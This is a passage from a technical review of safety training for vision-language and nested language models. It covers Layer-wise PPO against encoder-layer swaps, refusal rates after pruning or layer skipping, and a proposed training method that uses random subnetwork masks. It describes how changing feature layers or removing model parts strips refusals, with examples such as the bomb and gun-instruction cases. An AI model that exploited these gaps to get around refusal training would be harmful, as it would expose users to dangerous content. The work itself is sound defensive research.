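The algorithm next has to decide which tokens deserve credit for the score. It trains a value function, $V$, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a reply. Let $s_t$ be everything the language model has to go on before writing token $t$, namely the layer-$l$ image vectors, the request and the reply so far. If $r_t$ is the reward received at that point, the prediction error is

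$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive error means that things went better than expected after the model chose this token. The algorithm adds the errors from this token and later ones, with less and less weight on the later ones, to get the token's advantage:

$$g_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ puts less weight on the value function's next prediction, which is steady but can be wrong, and more on the rewards that followed, which are accurate on average but vary a lot from one reply to the next.

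Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. PPO tracks the change with a ratio. For a token $a_t$, this is the probability under the updated model, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote the reply, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Both probabilities depend on the layer-$l$ features, since those are part of $s_t$. The training then maximizes

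$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\, g_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, g_t\big)\Big].$$

The clipping removes any incentive to change a token's probability too much at once. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice, and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't improve it any more.

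A second restraint is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It discourages the model from drifting into strange replies that happen to score well with the reward model. The penalty's weight starts at 0.2 and adjusts during training.

### What the improvement bound guarantees

Bachu and colleagues argue that each round of L-PPO training reduces the model's vulnerability at the chosen layer. They describe this vulnerability as expected regret, the gap between the reward that the best possible model would earn with layer-$l$ features and the reward that the current model earns.

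The argument belongs to a family of results in reinforcement learning. The best-known version comes from trust region policy optimization, the method from which PPO developed. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that model $\pi$ can expect, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + G - C \max_s \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\, g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

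$G$ is the total advantage expected from the new model's choices in situations the old model reaches, and $g_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible advantage. The last term is a penalty for how much the model has changed. If $G$ is larger than the penalty, the expected reward must rise.

This means that an update meeting the condition raises the reward model's average score when the features come from layer $l$. The bound doesn't cover any other layer, because every situation $s$ in the formula contains layer-$l$ vectors. It also doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate. If the reward model scores a harmful reply highly, the bound also applies to training that makes such replies more common.

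Practical training does not strictly meet the condition either. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times $g_{\max}$, so only tiny updates would qualify. PPO takes larger steps and relies on clipping to limit their size. This usually works well, but the evidence for L-PPO has to come from its measured results.

### How much the training helped

Averaged across layers, the training reduced Llama Guard's rate of harmful answers from 64.62% to 37.96% on the 100 prompts described above. On two other test sets, the rate fell from 50.58% to 10.50% and from 62.68% to 42.42%. More than a third of harmful requests still succeeded on two of the three sets. UC Riverside wrote in a press release about the work, *AI ahead warning sign* (2025), that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions, but these figures do not support that claim.

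The test may also have been easier than it seems, because some test prompts may have resembled requests the model saw in training. RedTeam 2K, which supplied the training requests, and the set of 100 test prompts both draw partly on AdvBench.

Bachu and colleagues also compared L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows Llama Guard's rates on the 100 prompts.

| Encoder layers | Before | After L-PPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
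|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75.4% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Middle | 70.0% | 47.5% | 69.0% |
| Late | 48.5% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| Average | 64.6% | 38.0% | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped at the early layers but hardly at all at the middle ones. At the late layers, the average toxicity score rose from 11.0 to 12.5. The researchers suspect that supervised training overfits because it rewards the model for matching exact words. They also observed that once a supervised model had begun a harmful answer, it tended to continue. This comparison covers only one model and one test set, so it is weak evidence against supervised training in general.

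The improvement was larger when volunteers judged the replies than when Llama Guard did. On the same prompts, the share of replies the volunteers judged harmful fell from 50.2% to 16.7%. On AdvBench requests paired with photographs from MS-COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, it fell from 62.5% to about 17.8%. The late layers improved the most on the first set of prompts, from 66.0% to 12.7%.

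The early layers improved least by the volunteers' ratings on both sets. Their scores from the reward model also rose only from 0.57 to 0.62, while the middle layers' scores rose from –0.34 to 0.46 and the late layers' from –0.52 to 0.90. Bachu and colleagues think the reward model is part of the reason. It was trained on people's choices between well-formed replies, so it has little basis for scoring the incoherent text that early layers sometimes produce, and unreliable scores give the language model little useful guidance. The gains in reward are weaker evidence of safety than the other results, because the training was designed to raise the reward.

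Individual replies show how uneven the improvement was. With layer 22, the trained model properly refused a request it had previously answered. With layer 15, its reply to a request for a website about making a gun shrank from a plan to a single sentence saying that making one was possible. With layer 17, it still listed steps for making drug equipment. In the bomb example, the trained model reading layer 15 said it was not sure what the user was asking. That is much safer than giving instructions, but it suggests that part of the fall in harmful answers came from confusion rather than refusal.

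The training did not make the model refuse more harmless requests overall. Bachu and colleagues paired 150 harmless XSTest questions with MS-COCO photographs and searched the replies for refusal phrases. Refusals fell from 8.4% to 6.5% at the early layers and from 2.7% to 2.3% at the middle layers, but rose from 2.9% to 3.2% at the late layers. This method would not count a confused reply as a refusal, so it could miss a loss of helpfulness like the one in the bomb example.

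To measure ordinary usefulness, they compared accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, before and after training for each group of layers. They concluded that the training preserved the model's usefulness on safe prompts. Their sample replies for layers 11, 17 and 21 fit this conclusion, since the trained model's answers are a little shorter but still sensible.

### One layer at a time

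Bachu and colleagues designed L-PPO to work "on a per-layer basis". This probably means they trained a separate adapter for each layer and tested it with features from that layer, but they do not state how many adapters they trained. With one per encoder layer, LLaVA-1.5 would need up to 24.

Separate adapters would not give the model refusal invariance. Anyone who changed the feature layer would also have to load the matching adapter, and a programmer who only wanted better object counting would have no obvious reason to look for one. A single adapter that worked for every layer would solve this problem, because the developer could build it into the released weights.

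The researchers give two reasons for not training all layers together. Each encoder layer represents images differently, so they expect that a single adapter might protect each layer less well than a separate adapter would. They also worry that a single adapter might make the model less useful. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are predictions, not experimental results. The researchers suggest that future work could transfer what the model learns at one layer to others, or impose a safety constraint across all of them.

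Because the harm in these tests lies entirely in the text, a language model could in principle learn to refuse harmful requests whatever the image vectors look like, and that rule would work for every layer. Training at a single layer does little to encourage this, since the model can rely on features peculiar to that layer. Choosing the layer at random during training would make those features less useful. The rule would not cover harmful pictures, though, because the model has to recognize that harm from the image vectors themselves.

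A direct test would be to train an adapter at one layer and measure refusals at all the others. If an adapter trained at layer 15 also restored refusals at layers 10 and 20, training at a few layers might protect the whole encoder. If it helped only at layer 15, or made the default layer worse, that would support the researchers' worry about conflict between layers.

No published follow-up appears to have trained one model to refuse across several encoder layers. The nearest later study, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), suppresses unsafe internal activity while a model runs and compares the effect at different depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the researchers intervened in layers 16 to 24, compared with 26.8% for layers 1 to 12 and 23.8% for layers 25 to 35. In Qwen2.5-VL, intervening in the middle layers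 again gave the lowest attack success rate, 11.5%, but the rate for the early layers was only slightly higher, at 12.1%. These results may help developers decide where to apply a repair, but they do not show whether it would hold if the image features came from a different encoder layer.

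## How can one set of weights be trained to work at many depths and widths?

Researchers train one set of weights to work at many sizes by switching parts of the network off during training, so that the remaining parts learn to work without them. They developed these methods to make deep networks easier to train and to fit one model onto many devices. The methods work well enough that NVIDIA and Google have released language models that contain smaller ones. The main papers on nested language models report in detail how capable the model is at each size, but none reports how often it refuses at each size.

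### Skipping layers at random

Methods for training at many depths start from stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues designed in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) for image classifiers with hundreds of layers. These classifiers took very long to train, and the training signal tended to fade before it reached the early layers.

These classifiers consist of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running state much as a transformer layer does. At every training step, a random draw decides which blocks run. Hayou and Ayed (2021) describe this as multiplying block $l$ by a random variable $\delta_l$, which is 1 with survival probability $p_l$ and 0 otherwise. The values of $\delta_l$ form a depth mask, and the training program draws a new one at every step. Huang and colleagues lower the survival probability in a straight line from the first block to the last:

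$$p_l = 1 - \frac{l}{L}\,(1 - p_L).$$

Early blocks survive most often because all the later ones depend on their output. In a network with 54 blocks and a final survival probability of 0.5, the first block runs in 99% of steps, the 27th in 75% and the last in half. The expected number of running blocks is the sum of these probabilities,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{54} p_l = 54 - 0.5 \times \frac{55}{2} = 40.25,$$

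so a typical step uses about 40 blocks and needs about a quarter less computation.

After training, all 54 blocks run. Each block now contributes every time instead of only some of the time, so the network scales down the block's output by its survival probability, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Reading Group* (2016) explains. Huang and colleagues used the method to train networks more than 1,200 layers deep, and reached an error of 4.91% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

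The method was meant to improve the complete network, and the shallower versions were not intended for use. The 54-block case shows why it would prepare a model poorly for large cuts. The number of running blocks has a standard deviation of only about three, so nearly every training step uses between 31 and 49 blocks. A 27-block version would almost never come up. The complete network would also almost never come up, since its chance of being sampled is about one in 22 million at each step. It works well anyway, so a network can perform well under a mask that was practically never used in training. But a developer who needs a much shallower version to work should sample that depth deliberately rather than rely on this.

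LayerDrop, which Fan, Grave and Joulin introduced in 2019, applied the same idea to transformers and also used the shallow networks after training. Once a model has been trained with randomly skipped layers, an engineer can delete, say, every second layer and run the rest with no further training. The drop rate has to suit the number of layers to be deleted. If a 16-layer model drops each layer one time in five, it runs about 13 layers on average, and eight or fewer in only 0.7% of steps. A higher rate trains the shallow versions more and the deep ones less.

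Early exit requires an additional change to training, because the final step that turns the state into word probabilities has only received the last layer's output. LayerSkip (2024) therefore adds the prediction errors at intermediate layers to the training loss, so that the final step also learns to use their outputs. It also skips layers during training, later ones more often. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, list LayerSkip among methods that support both early exit and self-speculative decoding. Of the two, only self-speculative decoding preserves the complete model's refusals.

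### Training several widths at once

Narrowing a layer poses a similar problem, because the remaining neurons have to produce a usable result without the others. Slimmable networks, which Yu and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, can run at a few preset widths, such as a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each layer. A narrower version uses the first part of every layer in the wider ones. Each training step runs every preset width on the same batch of images and adds up the errors before changing the weights.

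That becomes too slow when there are many possible widths. In 2019 Yu and Huang proposed the sandwich rule, which always trains the two extremes and samples only a few widths in between. One training step works like this:

1. Run the full-width network on a batch of images and measure its error against the correct labels.
2. Run the narrowest network and two networks of random width on the same batch, and measure how far their predictions are from the full-width network's.
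3. Add up the resulting gradients and update the shared weights once.

The rule relies on accuracy rising steadily with width. If a middle-sized network does at least as well as the narrowest and no better than the widest, improving those two should improve every network between them. It is unknown whether refusals also rise steadily with width.

The second step is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For a language model, the student matches the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token $v$, usually by minimizing

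$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}.$$

Training on the teacher's token probabilities gives the student more information than training on the single correct token, because the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as good. Learning from a teacher can also pass on the teacher's faults. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained pruned models on answers from the unpruned ones, Qwen started refusing harmless questions again.

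Once-for-All (Cai et al., 2019) trained image networks that could vary in depth, width and filter size. Its method, progressive shrinking, first trains the largest network alone. It then samples versions with smaller filters, later adds versions with fewer layers, and finally adds narrower ones, using the largest network as the teacher. Smaller networks enter training only after the shared weights work well, which limits the disruption to the largest network. After training, an automatic search picks a good subnetwork for each device.

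Few language-model developers use these methods in their original form, but Godey and Artzi trace NVIDIA's elastic language models to slimmable networks and Once-for-All.

### MatFormer's nested neurons

Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *MatFormer*, simplified the training for transformers. They narrowed only the feed-forward part of each layer and chose four widths, equal to an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its neurons. A version of width $m_i$ uses the first $m_i$ neurons:

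$$\text{FFN}_i(x) = \sigma\big(x\, W_1[0{:}m_i]^{\top}\big)\, W_2[0{:}m_i],$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layer's two weight matrices, $[0{:}m_i]$ keeps their first $m_i$ rows and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each version therefore contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls.

At each training step the program picks one of the four versions at random, uses that width in every layer, and updates the weights as if no other version existed. Over many steps, this minimizes the weighted average

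$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of picking version $\mathcal{M}_i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is its ordinary prediction error.

Their largest language model had 850 million parameters, and each of its four widths was trained on 80 billion tokens. The first neurons are part of every width, so they were trained on all 320 billion tokens. The last half of the neurons are part of only the largest width, so they were trained on 80 billion.

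Devvrit and colleagues compared this with four separately trained models and with two older ways of sharing weights. One, based on DynaBERT, trains all four widths at every step. The other, following Once-for-All, picks a random width for each layer. They left distillation out of both, so the comparison tests only how to choose sizes during training. The table shows prediction error on new text (the average negative log probability of the correct token); lower is better.

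| Training method | 582M | 620M | 696M | 850M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate models | 3.017 | 2.971 | 2.910 | 2.840 |
| MatFormer | 2.970 | 2.934 | 2.886 | 2.843 |
| All widths at every step | 2.993 | 2.942 | 2.895 | 2.854 |
| Random width in each layer | 3.010 | 2.935 | 2.890 | 2.863 |

MatFormer's three smaller versions beat separate models of the same size, and the largest roughly matched its counterpart. Training all the widths at every step did worse because, for the same amount of text, it made only a quarter as many updates. As in the 54-block example, picking a random width for each layer mostly trained medium-sized models, because the choices averaged out. The results lagged MatFormer's most at the smallest and largest sizes.

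The sampling probabilities determine which size benefits. When Devvrit and colleagues sampled the largest version 41% of the time instead of 25%, its error fell to 2.829, better than the separate model's. But the smallest version's error rose to 3.010, and it lost nearly all of its advantage.

A MatFormer model can also work at sizes it was not trained at. An engineer can use one width in the first layers and another in the rest, which Devvrit and colleagues call Mix'n'Match. With 55% of the largest model's computation, a mixed model lost about 1% in accuracy, while the nearest trained size lost 2%. This matters for training on random subnetworks because such training can sample only some of the masks that people might later use.

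The mixtures worked best when they were close to the configurations used in training. Devvrit and colleagues recommend changing the width gradually from layer to layer, with the wider layers last. They found that a mix of the two middle widths would probably beat a mix of the narrowest and widest with a similar number of parameters. They attribute this to training, which always used one width throughout the model. Four choices in each of 16 layers give more than four billion mixtures, and the evidence covers a small and carefully chosen share.

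Most of these experiments trained models from scratch, whereas safety fine-tuning starts with a finished model. In a closer test, Devvrit and colleagues took an image classifier with ordinary pretraining and used nested widths only in the final fine-tuning. The full-size version scored 85.6% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the same as when they used nested widths throughout. At about half the size, it scored 82.8%, compared with 85.0% when they used nested widths throughout. Fine-tuning alone can therefore teach a finished network to work at several sizes, with some loss of accuracy at the smaller ones.

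### Smaller reasoning models inside larger ones

NVIDIA's Nemotron Elastic and Star Elastic apply nested training to already-trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory.

For Nemotron Elastic, Taghibakhshi and colleagues first ranked the parts of the 12-billion-parameter model by importance. For layers, they removed each one in turn and measured how much the model's output scores changed:

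$$s_j = \frac{\sum (\mathcal{M}_{\text{full}} - \mathcal{M}_{-j})^2}{\sum \mathcal{M}_{\text{full}}^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{\text{full}}$ is the complete model's scores and $\mathcal{M}_{-j}$ is the scores without layer $j$. They removed the least important layer and repeated the test on the remaining layers, since removing one layer can make another more important. The result depends on the sample text, so a layer that mattered mainly for refusing would get a low importance score unless the sample included harmful requests.

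During training, a small network called a router receives a target size and chooses how much of each kind of component to keep. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\lvert C - \hat{C}\rvert,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the router's choice, such as its parameter count, and $\hat{C}$ is the target. At first the router blends several candidate masks in proportion to their probabilities, which allows it to learn by gradient descent. The blend sharpens towards a single mask as training continues.

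The first stage used about 65 billion tokens in passages of up to 8,192 tokens, and the second used 45 billion in passages six times as long. Together they produced all three sizes, while NVIDIA's earlier compression method would have needed an estimated 750 billion tokens to make the two smaller ones. The 6-, 9- and 12-billion-parameter versions averaged 70.6, 76.0 and 77.4 on six tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The original 12-billion model averaged 77.4, and a separately compressed 9-billion model averaged 76.0.

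When the program picked all three sizes equally often in the second stage of training, the largest model got worse at hard problems while the smallest improved. Taghibakhshi and colleagues changed the proportions to 50% for the largest, 30% for the middle and 20% for the smallest. This raised the largest model's score from 72.3 to 75.8 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 61.1 to 63.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model's GPQA score fell from 55.3 to 53.8. A developer who trained many subnetworks to refuse would likewise have to check that the complete model had not become worse.

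Star Elastic extends the method to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Training used about 160 billion tokens. The table uses results from Taghibakhshi and colleagues to compare the three nested sizes with the original model.

| Test | 12B | 23B | 30B | Original 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.5 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
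| Graduate science (GPQA) | 57.4 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench, by prompt) | 64.0 | 67.4 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Airline customer service (Tau-Airline) | 24.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 |

The largest version keeps nearly all of the original's ability, but the smallest loses much more of some abilities than others. The smallest keeps 89% of the 30-billion version's score in competition maths but only 57% of its score in airline customer service. A good score on one ability is therefore a poor guide to another, even after training designed to preserve all of them.

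Depth was harder to vary than width. In an early comparison, Taghibakhshi and colleagues cut a base model by 15%, either by removing layers or by narrowing them, and then trained each version by distillation on 25 billion tokens. The narrower model kept 98.1% of the original's average score, and the shallower one kept 95.2%. The three released sizes all have the same number of layers, partly because of a plan to let one size reuse another's stored internal states.

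Star Elastic can already use one size of the model to think and another to answer. Thinking with the 23-billion-parameter version and answering with the 30-billion-parameter one gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Compared with the usual way of limiting a model's thinking, mixing sizes raised accuracy by up to 16% and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 1.9. At present the second model has to process the whole text again when it takes over, so reusing the first model's processing would help.

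To see whether that step is necessary, Taghibakhshi and colleagues had the 6-billion-parameter Nemotron Elastic model process school maths problems and passed its stored states to the 12-billion-parameter model, which wrote the answers. Accuracy was 90.2%, against 90.9% for the larger model alone. The two sizes evidently represent these problems in similar ways. Assuming the same for harmful requests would be risky, because Li and Harris found that FlexiDepth lost most of its safety by skipping layers while it read the prompt. If Nemotron Elastic behaved similarly, a large model that answered from a small model's reading of the prompt could inherit the small model's failure to refuse.

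### Stacking small models into larger ones

MatFormer narrows the feed-forward blocks but keeps every layer and attention head, so its smallest versions are still fairly large. Godey and Artzi avoid this by stacking models. Their smallest model has 24 layers and 500 million parameters. Feeding its output into ten wider layers makes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and adding five even wider layers makes a 3-billion-parameter model. At each junction, they rescale the smaller model's output and fill the extra width with fresh information about the input tokens. Each size has its own final step for predicting the next token.

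Running the largest model also produces the predictions of the smaller ones along the way, so every training step can include all three. Each smaller model $m$ learns partly from the text and partly from the largest model:

$$\mathcal{L}^m = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^m_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^m_{\text{distill}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

After 35 billion tokens, the three nested models averaged 46.5%, 52.2% and 53.3% on seven multiple-choice tests. Separately trained models scored 47.0%, 52.4% and 53.5%. The nested models used 36% less computation in total.

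Godey and Artzi also measured how often different sizes agreed on the most likely next token. Agreement between the two largest was 5.7% higher than between separately trained models of the same sizes. Shared weights and distillation both contribute to the increase. In trials with smaller models, increasing $\alpha$ brought the small models' predictions closer to the largest one's. But at $\alpha = 0.5$ the largest began to fall behind a separately trained model, and at 0.7 every size got worse.

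### Would refusals carry over as well?

These experiments are good evidence that one set of weights can support general ability at several sizes, but they provide no direct evidence about refusals. Devvrit and colleagues trained their language models only to predict text, as did Godey and Artzi, so neither team's models had trained refusals to preserve. Godey and Artzi list alignment and other post-training as an open question for nested models. NVIDIA started from finished models, but its published tests cover maths, science, programming, knowledge, instruction following and customer service, and none measures refusals of harmful requests at any size.

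Distillation may help preserve refusals in the smaller models. If the training text includes harmful requests and the teacher refuses them, every smaller model learns to copy those refusals. The healing experiments support this. Pruned models regained refusals when the training data included safety prompts, and Qwen regained far fewer without them.

High agreement between sizes would not settle the question either. If a small model and a large one choose the same next token 99% of the time on ordinary text, the remaining 1% might be harmless differences in wording. It might also include the first word of many replies to harmful requests, which often determines whether a model refuses or helps. An average over ordinary text cannot distinguish these cases. FlexiDepth kept its knowledge but lost much of its safety, so the worse case is possible.

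Taghibakhshi and colleagues have released the weights of Nemotron Elastic, so outside researchers could easily run the missing test by giving the same harmful and harmless requests to the 6-, 9- and 12-billion-parameter versions and comparing how often each refuses.

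## How would random subnetworks be built into safety fine-tuning?

A developer would draw a new mask at each training step, then train the model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones with that mask in place. Researchers have tested most parts of this procedure separately, often for other purposes, but how they fit together here is inferred rather than shown by experiment.

### The objective

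The training needs a probability distribution $q$ over the masks in the family $\mathcal{M}$, a set $H$ of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and a set $B$ of harmless prompts. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ when mask $m$ is in place. The loss for one mask is then

$$L(\theta, m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in H}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m)\big)\Big].$$

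The first term falls as the subnetwork becomes more likely to refuse harmful prompts. The second measures how far its answers to harmless prompts have moved from those of a reference model, such as a frozen copy of the complete model from before training. These terms stand in for the attack success rate $A(m)$ and the over-refusal rate $O(m)$, which training can't minimize directly because a yes-or-no judgement about a reply has no gradient.

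$\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Choosing it requires measuring the rates of both over-refusal and refusal of unsafe prompts, because when Dhoka and colleagues healed pruned models, the runs that lowered over-refusal often lowered refusals of unsafe prompts too.

The simplest goal is to minimize the average loss over masks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}\big[L(\theta, m)\big].$$

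*AttentiveNAS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) trained image supernetworks on an average of this form, with ordinary prediction error as the loss. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a version for safety, switching off neurons at random and averaging two losses over the random masks, one for refusals and one for harmless answers.

### Training on the weakest masks

A developer who wants refusal invariance in its worst-case form would minimize the largest loss instead:

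$$\min_\theta\; \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\; L(\theta, m).$$

With three or ten masks, the developer can compute every loss and train on the worst. A larger family needs a shortcut, such as WorstUp, which Wang and colleagues tested. At each step they sampled $k$ subnetworks, estimated which was performing worst, and trained that one. When they compared losses on the current batch, they limited $k$ to 3 because this method takes $k-1$ extra forward passes. To compare 50 at a time, they trained a small program to predict a subnetwork's accuracy from its configuration. The predicted ranking closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

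With the predictor, WorstUp clearly raised the accuracy of the worst subnetworks compared with uniform sampling. It did not make the best ones worse, and the best of the smallest networks gained about 0.3 percentage points. However, these were image classifiers, and the ranking of their subnetworks hardly changed from early in training to the end. Safety training is meant to improve the weakest subnetworks, which might change the ranking and quickly make a predictor of refusals out of date.

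Wang and colleagues compared each subnetwork only with others that needed the same amount of computation. Safety training should limit its comparisons in a similar way. Otherwise the search would keep selecting the most heavily pruned subnetworks, whose loss is high because they can barely write a sentence.

A small $k$ also makes rare failures slow to find. If one mask in 100 is unsafe, a sample of three masks includes an unsafe one 3% of the time, and a sample of 50 does about 39% of the time. Once the developer finds a weak mask, it makes sense to raise its probability in $q$ instead of waiting for it to be sampled again.

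### The supervised training loop

With supervised fine-tuning, one step of the average version would work like this:

1. Draw a mask $m$ from $q$. For the worst-case version, draw several masks of similar size and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Take a batch of harmful prompts with refusals and a batch of harmless prompts with the reference model's answers.
3. Run both batches through the subnetwork that $m$ picks out, and compute $L(\theta, m)$.
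4. Run the same batches through the complete model and add its loss, in the spirit of the sandwich rule, so that the default version doesn't deteriorate.
5. Update the shared weights once, using the combined gradient.

Every few hundred steps, the developer would measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts under a sample of masks, and adjust $q$ or $\lambda$. After training, the weights run in ordinary software, and anyone who removes parts of the model gets a subnetwork that has had some training in refusal.

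The mask should stay the same for the whole prompt and reply, because a pruned model lacks the same layers at every token. Dropout, the usual way of switching off neurons at random, often changes the mask from token to token. Xie and colleagues, for example, drew a separate random mask for every neuron at every token, in addition to a fixed mask on the neurons that contributed most to refusal. When a neuron is missing at one token but present at the next, attention may be able to recover the lost information from the other token, which isn't possible in a deployed subnetwork because the neuron is missing at every token.

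### Reinforcement learning under a mask

Reinforcement learning requires two changes. The subnetwork has to write the reply, since the complete model's replies would not reveal what the subnetwork gets wrong. The training program must then record the mask and use it again when it updates the weights. PPO's probability ratio becomes

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t, m)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t, m)},$$

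with the same $m$ in both halves. Layer-wise PPO already does this for a fixed feature layer.

A subnetwork might begin a good refusal with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.3. If the program then computes the numerator of the ratio with the full model, which gives that token 0.9, the ratio starts at 3 before any weight has changed. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping treats this as an update that has already gone too far, so the model learns nothing from the good refusal. Likewise, if the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the model learns nothing from a bad reply.

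Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, showed why reusing the mask is correct. They treated the mask as part of the model's action, so the probability of choosing mask $m$ and token $a$ together is $p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log\big[p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m),$$

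because $p(m)$ does not depend on the weights. The stored mask therefore gives an unbiased gradient for average reward. The argument would need an extra term if the model used a trained router to choose its own masks.

The experiments compared matching and mismatched masks on simulated robots and Atari games. On a running robot with a quarter of the network's neurons switched off, PPO with matching masks reached 82% of its score without dropout, while PPO with mismatched masks reached 21%. The gap was smaller in the Atari games, and in a few settings mismatched masks did better. Transformers may be especially sensitive to a mismatch. In a small GPT-style network, switching off 10% of activations changed the chosen actions about as much as switching off 75% did in a simpler network.

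Large language models provide better evidence that reusing the mask is practical. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which feed-forward blocks, or experts, process each token, which amounts to using a different mask for each token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) includes the choice of experts in both the numerator and denominator of the probability ratio, and explains that a mismatch between the two undermines the approximation the training relies on.

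Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often such mismatches occur. They generated the model's replies with one program and trained it with another, as is common, and tiny rounding differences between the two programs sent 94% of tokens to a different expert in at least one layer. Several training runs collapsed after 60 to 120 steps. When they recorded the experts used for each reply and reused them in training, none of the runs collapsed, and training was only 3.45% slower.

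The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls the technique the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) builds it into a training system for production use. These tools record which experts the router chose, so they don't work on a dense model, which has no router. A developer would have to add support for layer and width masks to both the program that generates replies and the one that trains the model. The masks would need very little storage, since a layer mask for a 32-layer model takes 32 bits per reply.

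Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, score a reply by comparing it with other replies to the same prompt. All the replies being compared should be generated with the same mask. Otherwise, training would partly reward replies for coming from a stronger subnetwork, and updating the weights can't change which subnetwork is drawn.

### What the improvement bound covers

The improvement bound for Layer-wise PPO covers a single feature layer, but it extends to random layers if the chosen layer is treated as part of the starting state. Before each reply, the program draws a layer much as it draws a prompt, then keeps that layer fixed. The same reasoning works for depth and width masks if the mask $m$ is treated as an input to the model.

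Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the expected reward under mask $m$. The quantity that the training improves is then

$$J_q(\pi) = \sum_{m} q(m)\,J_m(\pi),$$

and the bound becomes

$$J_q(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J_q(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_m q(m)\,G_m - C\max_{s,\,m}\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s,m),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s,m)\big),$$

where $G_m$ is the total advantage expected under mask $m$. If the weighted sum of advantages exceeds the penalty, the average reward must rise. But nothing prevents $G_m$ from being negative for some masks, so one layer can get worse while the average improves.

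The reward scores from Bachu and colleagues show how large such a loss could be. After Layer-wise PPO, LLaVA-1.5's replies with late-layer features had an average reward of 0.90. Before the training, a reply that began to list materials for a bomb scored –1.33, which is 2.23 lower. Suppose a developer trains on all 24 encoder layers equally often, and 23 of them each gain 0.1 while the last falls from 0.90 to –1.33. The 23 gains total 2.3, so the average still rises. This would count as an improvement under the bound, although the last layer had gone from mostly acceptable replies to bomb instructions.

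A guarantee for every mask requires applying the original bound to each one separately and checking that $G_m$ exceeds that mask's penalty. With only a few masks, a developer could at least estimate each $G_m$ and reject updates that make any $G_m$ clearly negative. Training on the weakest mask does not remove the problem, because an update that helps that mask can harm another, which then becomes the weakest.

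### Learning to refuse whenever parts are missing

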